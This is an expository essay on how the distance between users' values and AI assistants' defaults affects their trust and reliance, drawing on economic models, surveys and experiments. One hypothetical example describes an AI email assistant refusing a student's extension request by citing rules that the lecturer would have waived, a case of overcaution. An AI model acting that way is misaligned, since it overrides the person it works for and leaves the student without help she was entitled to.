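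That conclusion depends on the squared error, which makes a miss of 2 four times as bad as a miss of 1. If it were only twice as bad, precaution would help less. The conclusion also depends on the basic model's assumption that users decide in advance whether to work with the AI. The paper simulates a variant in which they look at the output first and redo the task if the error exceeds Γ. This limits the loss for the user at distance 2, who rejects the default and loses 1.4 instead of 4.0. Checking first works well for an abstract, because a writer can quickly see that it is too long, but less well for advice about a job abroad, where the misfit may lie in a consideration that the answer never mentions.

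The parameters λ and Γ are also the same for everyone in the basic model, and their values of 1 and 1.4 are illustrations, not estimates. Small changes to these values can reverse the recommendation. At distance 2, steering beats working alone only while λ is below about 1.4. A user who writes in her third language, or who has never had to put her reasons into words, could easily have a λ 40% higher than someone fluent, and she would then do better working alone. Castro and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that the most unusual users are also the most skilled at communicating with an AI. The model doesn't show which is more common.

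If Γ varies between users, the people who stop using AI may not be those furthest from its defaults. In one of the paper's simulations, the burden of working alone rises with distance, as 0.2 + 0.5d². Moderately unusual users, at distances between about 0.64 and 1.27, then work without AI, while the most unusual users generally keep using it because working alone would be worse for them. The pattern reverses if unusual people are particularly good at working alone. For the woman with the job offer, Γ depends on things like whether she has a sister who will talk it through with her and whether she can afford a lawyer, and neither has much to do with how unusual her values are.

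Castro and colleagues' model also places all preferences on a single line. They expect their results to carry over to many dimensions, because the same forces operate along each one. That seems right for a user who knows where she differs from the AI's defaults. But how far a real user differs varies by topic, which makes it much more important to be cautious on the right topics.

Suppose we extend the model to a task with ten independent features whose losses add up. A user is at distance 0.3 from the default on nine of them and at distance 2 on the tenth. If she accepts everything, her loss is 4.81. If she steers only on the tenth feature, her loss is 1.93. If she can't tell which feature is the problem and explains what she wants on all ten as thoroughly as the tenth requires, her loss is 9.56, about twice the loss from accepting everything. Excessive caution did little harm with one feature,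 but with many it can wipe out the whole benefit. The third premise, that lower trust is better aimed, therefore matters more than the one-dimensional model suggests.

Finally, the AI in the model is better than any real one, because it is given the exact precision of the user's signal and always returns the best guess based on what she has said. An assistant whose replies vary at random would leave a larger error for the same effort. But the AI in this model never asks her questions, unlike the AI in some other models, and a good question could make her effort more effective.

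### Advisers with aims of their own

The AI in this model also has no aim that competes with the user's. Its answers miss only because it lacks information about what she wants, so every extra sentence from her helps. Long before chatbots, economists studied a different problem, in which an adviser knows exactly what the user wants but would prefer that she do something else.

The classic treatment is *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). In their model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They show that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect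 statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

In the standard textbook example, the receiver's best action is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. He wants her to choose a number 0.1 higher. If she believed exact reports, he would add 0.1 to each, so she can't believe them. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.3. She then picks the middle of that interval, 0.65 or 0.15. If the number is exactly 0.3, he wants her to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. He therefore prefers 0.15 when the number is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to misreport. If he wanted her to go 0.25 or more too high, she couldn't believe anything he said.

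In this model, a gap between the adviser's preferences and the user's therefore reduces the information she gets from the advice. Explaining her values won't recover that information, because the adviser's ignorance of them didn't cause the loss. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the user does better as the two sets of preferences become more similar, provided that she and the adviser both settle on the most informative equilibrium.

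Political scientists have a related rule of thumb for delegation, the ally principle: a legislature or manager should give more discretion to agents whose preferences are closer to its own. The principle assumes other things are equal, and expertise often isn't. In the textbook example with squared losses, a receiver who ignores the adviser and guesses 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.083. If she listens to his vague report and decides for herself, her expected loss is 0.031. If she lets him decide, he uses everything he knows and overshoots by 0.1, so she loses only 0.01. She therefore does best by delegating to an expert who mildly disagrees with her. But if he wants to overshoot by 0.3, she loses 0.09 by delegating, which is worse than guessing.

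Under both theories, a distant user should rely less on what the other side produces by itself. But the theories imply different remedies, so it matters which one describes an AI assistant. The skew in current defaults looks mostly like the problem in the first theory, since models can often predict attitudes that their defaults don't reflect. Some features of an assistant are closer to the second. For example, if a developer has trained it not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues, a long account of the user's circumstances may not change that.

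How much a user should rely on the assistant can also differ within a single conversation. The assistant has better information than the woman about visas and tax, and there is no obvious gap between the answer that suits its developer and the one that suits her, so she can delegate that part. She has better information about her parents, and the model of Castro and colleagues fits that part better.

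### Learning from someone with different tastes

A sceptic could object that this puts too much weight on distance. People often learn from advisers who don't share their values, and an adviser is informative if her judgements rise and fall with yours. A film critic who gives every film two stars fewer than you would is far from you, but once you know her habit, you can use her reviews to choose what to see.

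Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2018), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. They placed people in simulated communities of 250 and used the other members' ratings to predict which of two jokes a person would find funnier. One method used the whole community's average rating. Others gave more weight to people whose past ratings resembled the person's own, or used only the ratings of the ten most similar people.

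The average correlation between two people's ratings of jokes was only 0.11, and copying a randomly chosen person gave the right answer about 54% of the time. Even so, the crowd's average was right in more than 70% of comparisons for people with mainstream tastes, and it helped many whose tastes matched the crowd's only loosely. But for people whose ratings tended to run against everyone else's, following the crowd did worse than chance.

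People need experience to find better advisers. With only a few jokes to compare, they couldn't tell who was similar to them, and methods that mostly averaged other people's opinions were best for more than four fifths of the population. Giving more weight to similar people did better than the plain average only after about 15 jokes. By 75 jokes, the averaging methods were best for only about a tenth of the population. For people with alternative tastes, however, the ten most similar people were the best guide even when they had little experience.

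If an AI's default works like the opinion of a crowd, the objection is right about most users. Someone whose values differ from the default but mostly agree with it should still listen to it, particularly on a subject that is new to her, where her own guess would be poor. The objection is wrong about someone whose values are opposed to the default. She would do better to ignore the default or, if she knew how reliably it was wrong for her, to treat its recommendation as a warning. Analytis and colleagues studied jokes, though, and a bad joke wastes only ten seconds. A user deciding whether to work abroad can't try 15 jobs there to find out whose advice suits her.

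An adviser with different preferences can even be more useful than one who agrees. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that narrows a long list of options for a person who sometimes misjudges her own preferences. She then chooses from the short list. In the paper's example, Alice picks the best of three driving routes 90% of the time and mistakes the second best for the best the other 10%. A map that ranks her worst route above her second best shows her only the best and the worst. This removes the route she confuses with the best, so she now chooses correctly every time.

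The benefit of disagreement depends on which options the user and the assistant rank differently. Song and colleagues prove that a user gains when the algorithm reverses the order of the options she values least, and loses when it demotes her favourite. If only her favourite is worth anything to her, the ideal assistant puts it first and ranks everything else in the opposite order to hers, while the worst one puts her favourite last. Disagreement more easily hurts a user who is very unsure of her own ranking, because she can't make good use of the options the assistant shows her.

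If the woman with the job offer would do best to stay near her parents and the assistant leaves that option off the shortlist, she can't recover it by choosing carefully among the rest. She would have to notice that something was missing. Her colleague can disagree with the assistant about his fourth and fifth choices without ending up worse off.

Song and colleagues also show why a developer might leave her in that position. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, an algorithm that maximises total welfare will cater entirely to the majority, and the 1% can end up worse off than with no help at all. A little randomness in the shortlist can reduce the harm, because an option that appears only occasionally is very valuable to the few who want it, and everyone else can ignore it with little trouble.

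## Whether people far from the defaults trust AI less

In the models, a user who is far from the default relies on the AI less because she knows how far she is from it. A real user has to notice the misfit, and it has to affect her trust more than everything else does, including how often the AI gets facts right and how much time it saves. The second premise assumes that this usually happens. Researchers have compared trust in AI between countries, social groups and individuals, and the results differ so much that evidence at one level can't replace evidence at another.

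### Trust by country

National figures are evidence against the premise that people far from the defaults trust AI less. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly collection of AI statistics. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of these people were willing to trust AI systems, with 39% willing in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stood out for high trust, heavy use and positive attitudes.

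Several of these countries also have values far from the models' defaults. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Egypt, India and China differed visibly from those defaults, and in Nigeria the advice that Jeripity Venkata studied was much more individualist than local opinion. But trust doesn't consistently rise with distance from the defaults. Norway and Switzerland both have strong self-expression values and comparatively high trust for advanced economies.

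A second survey series shows a similar regional pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which summarizes the polling company's survey of 32 countries, describes people in Asia and Latin America as more likely to be excited about AI and to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. But excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, and often the same people felt both. A country can therefore look trusting or wary depending on the question asked.

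Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. This fits the model of Castro and colleagues, in which users with worse alternatives have more reason to accept an imperfect default. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or lives hours from a doctor may sensibly use an assistant that a well-insured Dutch person would ignore. A lack of alternatives explains reliance better than trust, but the survey partly merges the two, since its examples of trusting AI include relying on its output and sharing information with it. Some of the 57% may be willing to use AI without expecting much of it.

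Employers and governments probably affect the answers too. About half of people in emerging economies reported some AI training or education, compared with a third in advanced economies. In India, around 85% to 90% of respondents said their organisation supported AI through its strategy, training and governance, according to Stanford HAI. In the same report, trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. People who expect their government to catch dangerous products have a reason to trust AI whether or not its advice suits them.

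Attitudes toward AI can also change faster than values. Between 2024 and 2025, concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India, more than in any other country in the Ipsos survey. Neither Indians' values nor the models' defaults are likely to have changed that much in a year.

In all 47 countries, respondents trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effects on people and society, so a high national score may mostly reflect confidence that the technology works. The woman with the job offer could share that confidence and still doubt that an assistant would give her parents proper consideration.

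The people who answered the online trust survey may also not be the ones with the largest value distance. Its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, so they may be closer to the defaults than the national averages from value surveys suggest. The gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but these controls can't fully correct for who takes part in online surveys. Stanford HAI points out that other data show AI adoption rising with national income, whereas in this survey workplace use was highest in several emerging economies.

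Even with perfect samples, the survey's averages wouldn't show whether individuals far from the defaults trust AI less. Suppose that 80% of people in emerging economies and 20% of people in advanced economies are far from the defaults, and the rest are close. The table shows two invented patterns of trust that both reproduce the survey's averages exactly.

| Share who trust AI | Emerging: far | Emerging: close | Emerging: average | Advanced: far | Advanced: close | Advanced: average |
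|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If distance lowers trust | 55% | 65% | 57% | 31% | 41% | 39% |
| If distance raises trust | 59% | 49% | 57% | 47% | 37% | 39% |

The second premise is true of everyone in the first row and false of everyone in the second row. The national averages can't distinguish between the two rows, because benefits, training and regulation could easily produce the difference between the two kinds of economy.

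Comparisons within countries slightly support the idea that people far from the defaults trust AI less. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people, people with higher incomes and university graduates were more likely to trust AI. In Santurkar and colleagues' study of early OpenAI models, people with higher incomes and more education also tended to have values closer to the models'. But people with higher incomes also reported more benefits from AI, and both they and graduates were more likely to have had training in it. Their trust could come from closer values, greater benefits or training.

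### Trust by social group

Comparing groups within one country removes some of these complications, because the groups share a government and mostly use the same products. A University of Michigan team surveyed a representative sample of Americans plus additional transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants (Haimson, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, 2025), for a total of 742 respondents (University of Michigan School of Information, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The team asked respondents what they thought of AI in general, how much it would benefit them at work and elsewhere, and whether they planned to use it.

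Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes toward AI. Transgender people were more negative than cisgender people, women more than men, and disabled people more than nondisabled people, especially if they were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. But Black participants were more positive than white participants.

The result for Black participants is hard to explain if being badly served by AI always lowers trust, since researchers have documented racial bias in hiring algorithms and surveillance. Haimson suggests that the result may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to the technology despite the harm, and he does not read it as a sign that AI works well for Black communities.

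He attributes the negative attitudes to bad experiences with AI that many people have had or heard about. Facial recognition often misclassifies transgender and nonbinary people, and some diagnostic systems have kept disabled people from getting care. These are good reasons for distrust, but they concern how well a system performs its task. A face scanner's mistake about someone's gender may well make that person warier of chatbots, but it is little evidence of how far a chatbot's advice on careers or marriage lies from their values.

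Other American studies agree on some groups and disagree on others. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which asked people for metaphors that describe AI, also found that women trusted AI less and non-white participants trusted it more. Non-white participants more often called AI a "genie" or a "god", while white participants more often called it a "search engine". The study found more trust among older people, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found more among the young.

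Whether a group appears to trust AI less can depend on the question asked. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an analysis of American attitudes, cites an earlier survey in which Black respondents were more worried than white ones that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. People with this worry could still view AI favourably in general. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies by function. Someone could welcome AI at work and distrust it in a hospital, and a single score for "attitude to AI" would hide the difference.

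More basically, group membership is a poor stand-in for values because demographic characteristics usually explain little of how people judge subjective questions, as Hu and Collier's work showed. A nonbinary student with progressive politics may dislike AI and still agree with a chatbot about most political questions, and so would have low trust but a small value distance. A Black churchgoer of 70 may like AI even though regular worshippers were among the people furthest from the early models, and so would have high trust but a large value distance.

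People can use a chatbot without trusting it. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) studies why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Its title suggests that some people consult a chatbot because they have no one else to ask, a reason that has little to do with the chatbot's values. The paper cites Scheuerman and colleagues, who found that language models can seem to affirm transgender people while perpetuating subtler forms of transphobia. A user who judges a model mainly by its friendly tone could easily miss this.

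Testing the premise properly would require asking each person and each model the same questions about values, calculating the distance between their answers, and then asking how much the person trusts that model. The group surveys measure only trust, and only in AI in general.

### When users learn what values the AI has

The distance between a user's values and the AI's can affect her trust only if she perceives it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats this perception as separate from both the real distance and trust. In its example, an AI assistant handles a lecturer's email while she is away. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses, citing the lecturer's own rules and past decisions. The lecturer would have made an exception. She may have had every reason to trust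 the assistant until then, because its earlier behaviour gave no sign of this difference.

Hegemann and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire using ratings from 607 people and confirmed its structure with another 259. It separately measures whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether it seems to act accordingly. The lecturer's assistant could have scored well on the first and badly on the second if it had recognized her sympathy for the student but still applied the rule. The questionnaire only became available in October 2026, so other researchers have had to study distance and trust with rougher measures.

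In the most direct experiment, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) told users what the AI's values were. They recruited 73 people in India and 76 in the United States, who each wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food, a festival or a request for leave. As participants typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to complete their sentences, and they could accept each suggestion or keep typing.

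The researchers also asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, at least ten times each, and turned the answers into a bar chart of "the AI's values". One group never saw the chart. A second saw it before writing. A third answered the same questions about their own values before seeing it, and a fourth saw their own answers next to the AI's. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI.

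On average, reliance was 20% lower in the three groups that saw the AI's values than in the group that didn't. The clearest drop was in the second group, from 36.4% of the text to 23.8%. The statistical test counted each person's two texts as separate observations, which makes this result look somewhat more certain than it is. The drops in the other two groups were not statistically significant.

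Among those who saw the chart, people whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. The regression coefficient was −0.025, and the link came mainly from differences in social values. Differences over religion, security and trust in other people had no clear effect. This is the closest thing to direct support for the second premise, although it concerns reliance rather than trust.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. On the 0-to-1 difference score that Gao and colleagues describe, the user furthest from the AI would take only 2.5 percentage points less of her text from it than a user who matched it perfectly. But their reported standard error of 0.006 is too small for that range and sample size. The regression may have used a wider scale, which would make the effect larger, perhaps several percentage points between two fairly ordinary users. Even so, other factors mattered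 more. Indian participants, for example, took much more of their text from the AI than Americans did.

Another result fits the premise less well. People who saw exactly where they and the AI disagreed should have become the most cautious, but they didn't rely on it significantly less than people who saw only the AI's values. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, or that participants may have found a bar chart of people's values too crude to take seriously. Either way, showing people how far their values are from the AI's doesn't reliably make them rely on it less.

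All of these users saw a chart of ChatGPT's positions on family and religion, which ordinary users don't see. Gao and colleagues also collected value scores from the first group, but they analysed the link with reliance only among those who saw the chart. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people whose values are further from the AI's rely on it less when nobody tells them about the distance, which is the question that matters most for the premise.

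### When nobody tells them

An experiment with workplace emails is closer to ordinary use. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had Japanese and American employees write to a supervisor to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. They wrote one email alone and could start the other two from an AI draft. One draft was direct, which is more typical of American emails, and the other was indirect and apologetic, which is more typical of Japanese ones. The researchers didn't tell participants which was which.

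People kept most of the draft whether its style was Japanese or American. About 90% of the words in Japanese participants' final emails came from the draft when its style was Japanese, and 87% when it was American. For Americans, the figures were about 94% and 95%, too close to tell apart. Drafts in the other culture's style still moved people's style much further from how they wrote alone than drafts in their own culture's style did.

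Style of address is narrower than values, though Sakai and colleagues trace it to values such as social harmony and self-expression. The result is a problem for the premise because the researchers deliberately chose the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast, which made the misfit unusually large. If people generally keep less of the text when the misfit is large, the effect should have been easy to see in this study.

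However, the experiment may understate how much people resist, because the analysis includes only those who opened both drafts. That left out 50 of the 139 Americans but only 3 of the 89 Japanese participants. One American who opened neither draft wrote, "I don't trust AI in cases that touch on very intricate matters." The analysis therefore excludes some of the wariest people, but the style of the drafts can't have put them off, because they decided before seeing one.

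Sakai and colleagues suggest that the Japanese participants edited the misfitting draft more because an email that isn't polite enough can offend a Japanese superior, while an American who apologises too much risks very little. If this is right, people correct a misfit when they expect it to harm them, which may have little to do with how far the draft is from their own style.

### Choosing between advisers

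In the emails, people could only keep or change the draft they were given. Park and colleagues instead let 121 people in the United States and Britain choose between advisers. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas. For each participant, one adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons that appealed to those values. A second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

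When people chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The preference is modest, since random choice would give each adviser 33%, but it suggests that people aren't automatically put off by an adviser that disagrees about what to do. The woman with the job offer might prefer an assistant that takes her duty to her parents seriously and argues that she can fulfil it best by earning more abroad.

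Some participants may instead have chosen the "disagreeing" adviser because they agreed with it. The questionnaire measures how people rank values in general, and someone who usually puts friends before achievement may still think that a particular work presentation matters more than a particular birthday party. The preference also weakened when people picked advisers for new tasks without seeing how the advisers would respond. In those choices, the adviser that matched on both gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only on reasons, and none of the three was consistently preferred.

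For these tasks, participants could also refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks were different from the others, but the 12% and 38% come from the same six situations, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. Evidently, many people who would ask an AI for advice don't want to let it decide for them, even if it argues from their own values.

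Value distance can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%, because the advisers' values didn't change between the two questions. People may have been thinking about who would take the blame, or whether they could undo a mistake. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might delegate differently if doing so actually saved them time.

People with stronger priorities, meaning a larger gap between the competing values in a dilemma, were more reluctant to consult an adviser or let one draft. The third of people with the weakest priorities refused every adviser in 5% of consulting choices and 16% of drafting choices, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the strongest. There was no clear link between the strength of people's priorities and their willingness to let an adviser act. However, someone with strong priorities, such as an ardent individualist, may still be quite close to the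 default.

The study also didn't include an adviser that disagrees with the user's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, which is the kind that would matter most here. All three advisers matched the participant's values in at least one of the two, so the results can't show whether people would recognise and avoid an adviser that matched in neither.

### What users say about cultural fit

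Many people want AI to fit their culture, which suggests that some notice when it doesn't. In a user survey reported in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of respondents in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore said it was at least somewhat necessary for AI to align with their culture. The reasons people gave for avoiding AI on subjects such as ethics or emotional support included a mismatch with their culture or values, unreliability or bias, and a lack of personal context. Most respondents said better cultural alignment would make them more willing to use AI for these subjects.

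Respondents can easily agree that cultural alignment is necessary, and they may overstate how much it affects what they do. The survey didn't compare their values with any model's defaults, so it can't show that those who complained of a mismatch were further from those defaults. The results also combine all four countries.

The answers do help explain how high trust and a large value distance can coexist. Respondents expected to use AI more in future than they already did, often by around 30% or more, for problem solving, ethical questions, emotional support and casual conversation. A woman in Shanghai may be enthusiastic about AI, think it doesn't quite understand family life in China, and plan to ask it about her family anyway. She would count as trusting in a survey that measured only whether people trust AI.

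In their main research, Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to abstract value questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations. Gao and colleagues' 15 questions and Park and colleagues' questionnaire therefore measure only roughly how far someone's values are from the AI's on the matter at hand. This kind of measurement error tends to hide real links, so the connection between distance and reliance could be stronger than these experiments suggest.

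### When distance lowers trust and when it goes unnoticed

The evidence doesn't support the second premise, that users far from the defaults generally trust AI less. Distance seems to lower trust mainly when something makes it visible, most clearly information from outside the conversation, such as Gao and colleagues' chart. People say they would react similarly to news about an AI's interests. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 46% said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, though someone would have to tell them about that influence too.

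A user can also notice for herself that she is far from the AI's defaults if it says or does something definite that she can compare with her own view. The lecturer would recognise the misfit as soon as she read the refusal sent in her name. If the assistant tells the woman with the job offer that her parents are adults who can arrange their own care, she will know at once that it sees the matter differently. It probably helps to have firm priorities, and to expect trouble if the output is wrong, as the Japanese employees may have done.

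Users can more easily miss their distance from the AI's defaults when the output is fluent and mostly usable, or when the mismatch lies in something the AI left out. Suppose the assistant gives the woman a balanced list of ten considerations that puts her parents seventh. Nothing on the list is false or offensive, and its thoroughness may well impress her. She could then trust the assistant more because of an answer that fits her badly.

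Warnings could make such cases easier to notice, but they may also make users doubt suggestions unrelated to the values in question. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions their participants received were neutral on the values in the chart, so much of the text that people became less willing to accept had little to do with the values they had read about.

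## Whether lower trust is better calibrated

A user who learns that an assistant doesn't share her values may start to doubt everything it writes, even its tax advice. The third premise, that lower trust is better calibrated, would then be false for her.

### Measuring the two errors

In a typical experiment on reliance, a person makes a decision alone, sees the AI's answer and can then change their mind. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only cases where the two answers differ at first. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the person declines.

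A person can bring the under-reliance rate to zero by accepting all advice, or the over-reliance rate to zero by refusing all of it, without using any judgement. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) therefore measures "calibrated trust", the share of correct advice that people follow minus the share of incorrect advice they follow. Someone who follows all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice scores 100 points. Accepting everything, refusing everything and tossing a coin all score zero, and following incorrect advice more often than correct advice gives a negative score.

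Lower trust by itself mostly leads people to accept fewer of an AI's wrong answers but reject more of its correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason had 20 doctors diagnose 30 cases each with help from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. After every case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Laypeople answering school science questions showed a similar pattern.

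The doctors' levels of trust weren't randomly assigned, so part of the link may reflect other differences, such as how sure they were of their own diagnoses. In later experiments, the researchers randomly varied what people saw. Giving reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and giving reasons against it when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Neither caused a matching rise in the opposite error. Showing the same kinds of reasons all the time helped less than showing them when people were likely to misjudge the answer.

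### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a user brings an assistant 100 tasks (the numbers here are invented). Seventy are factual, and the AI gets 95% of them right, compared with 75% for the user alone. The other 30 depend on her values. The AI's output suits her in 40% of these, compared with 90% for her own choice.

| What she does | Good factual results | Good value results | Total | Calibrated trust |
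|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 66.5 | 12 | 78.5 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 52.5 | 27 | 79.5 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | 59.5 | 19.5 | 79 | 0 |
| Accepts factual output, refuses the rest | 66.5 | 27 | 93.5 | 68 |

If she accepts the same share of the AI's output on every kind of task, the size of that share hardly affects her total number of good results. Going from full acceptance to complete refusal loses her 14 good results on factual tasks and gains her 15 on value tasks. If she accepts the output on factual tasks and refuses it on value tasks, she gains the 15 without losing the 14. She then gets as many good results as a colleague whose values are close to the default. If the AI's output suits him in 85% of the value tasks, he gets 92 good results by accepting everything, without having to sort the tasks.

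The near tie between accepting everything and refusing everything depends on the mix of tasks. A user with 30 factual tasks and 70 value tasks would get 85.5 good results by refusing everything and only 56.5 by accepting everything, so even indiscriminate distrust would help her a great deal. With 90 factual tasks and 10 value tasks, she would get 13 fewer good results by refusing everything than by accepting everything.

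If she recognises the kind of task three times out of four, she gets about 86 good results, and any accuracy above about 52% beats refusing everything. This favours the premise, since she needs only a little skill at telling the tasks apart. But she also gets about 86 good results if she rightly refuses all the value output and her doubt then makes her refuse half of the factual output as well.

### Why people far from the defaults might judge better

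People who share an assumption often don't notice it. If an assistant treats the job abroad as a purely personal decision, the woman with ageing parents notices the assumption, while a colleague who is eager to go just sees sensible advice. Someone who has spent years explaining her family to teachers, doctors and officials may also have learned where such assumptions usually turn up. That would help her tell which answers to trust, which is more useful than being suspicious of them all.

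Park and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), an interview study of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote, describes a participant who disliked AI but still took the chatbot's recommendations at face value. This person had to be reminded that the chatbot could be inaccurate before noticing that it had echoed their own opinions and never disagreed. When a chatbot contradicts a user, the contradiction itself serves as that reminder. The interview also suggests that a general dislike of AI is a poor substitute for such a reminder.

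People who are sure of their own view resist bad advice more than good advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. According to the study's statistical model, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about equally easy to persuade of truths and falsehoods, but at 90% confidence, the chatbot was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth.

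Many people are surer of their values than of the answer to a physics question, such as how a balloon moves in a braking car. A user with firm values might therefore reject the advice that doesn't suit her and keep the rest. But firm values can also make people stubborn. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that people with strong views more often resisted a chatbot's arguments, though this doesn't show that they resisted the right ones.

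A direct test of the premise would measure how far each user's values are from the model's, give all users a mix of output that would serve them well and output that would serve them badly, and compare how well users with near and distant values accept the first and reject the second. No known study has done this, perhaps partly because the questionnaire on perceived value alignment by Hegemann and colleagues is still new.

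Records of real conversations can't show whether lower trust is better calibrated for users with atypical values. In a set of almost half a million exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that gave them something to check. But a transcript doesn't show whether the user's doubt was justified, and it rarely shows how far her values are from the model's.

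### Health workers and the voice they liked least

Wadhwa and colleagues come closer than most researchers to answering this question, because they measured calibrated trust and tested whether it varied between people. In August 2024, they showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of four chatbots. All four gave the same content in different voices. One was neutral, one described what most health workers in the area do, one told stories about a fellow worker, and one cited the Health Department.

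Each worker saw four pieces of advice and decided whether to follow each one. Half of the advice was wrong. The questions ranged from routine ones, such as when to give a vaccine, to harder ones, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family resists. In a separate task, the workers compared pairs of chatbots and chose the one they preferred.

| Voice of the chatbot | Comparisons won | Calibrated trust, routine questions | Calibrated trust, harder questions |
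|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow worker's story | 53 of 61 | −15 | −6 |
| What most workers do | 36 of 61 | 30 | −9 |
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 26 | 32 |
| Health Department | 11 of 61 | 81 | 82 |

The workers were best at telling right advice from wrong when it came in the official voice, which they liked least. They followed about 90% of the correct advice in that voice and hardly any of the wrong advice, but they followed at least 90% of the wrong advice that came with a fellow worker's story. One worker said that she already knew the right answer, but "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared."

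This result supports the premise somewhat by showing that a source that feels remote can make people more selective without making them dismissive. It does not show that distance in values has this effect. The official voice may have reminded the workers of their training, which taught them what the department recommends. A false claim about official guidelines is easier to catch than a false story about a colleague.

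The numbers are also small enough that a few different decisions would have changed the scores noticeably. The workers accepted one of 11 wrong answers given in the official voice on routine questions, and one of 14 on harder ones.

Age, education and experience made no statistically significant difference. More experienced workers were about 15% less trusting overall on the harder questions, but that could mean better judgement or just more refusals. With only four decisions per person, the study could easily have missed a real difference in calibration. It didn't measure the workers' values, so it can't show whether those with unusual values were better judges.

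### When doubt about values spreads to facts

The main evidence against the premise comes from research on political disagreement. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked Americans to decide which coloured shapes were "blaps". The researchers had assigned the shapes at random, so nobody could learn to identify them. But participants could learn which of four other "people", who were in fact algorithms, were good at the task, because they saw each one's answers and the correct ones. They also saw whether each one shared their political opinions.

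Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other was guessing. Participants then chose whose answers to see, and they expected a bonus for doing well.

| Source | Share of choices | Competence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees politically, accurate | 33% | 75 |
| Agrees politically, guessing | 30% | 69 |
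| Disagrees politically, accurate | 24% | 63 |
| Disagrees politically, guessing | 13% | 56 |

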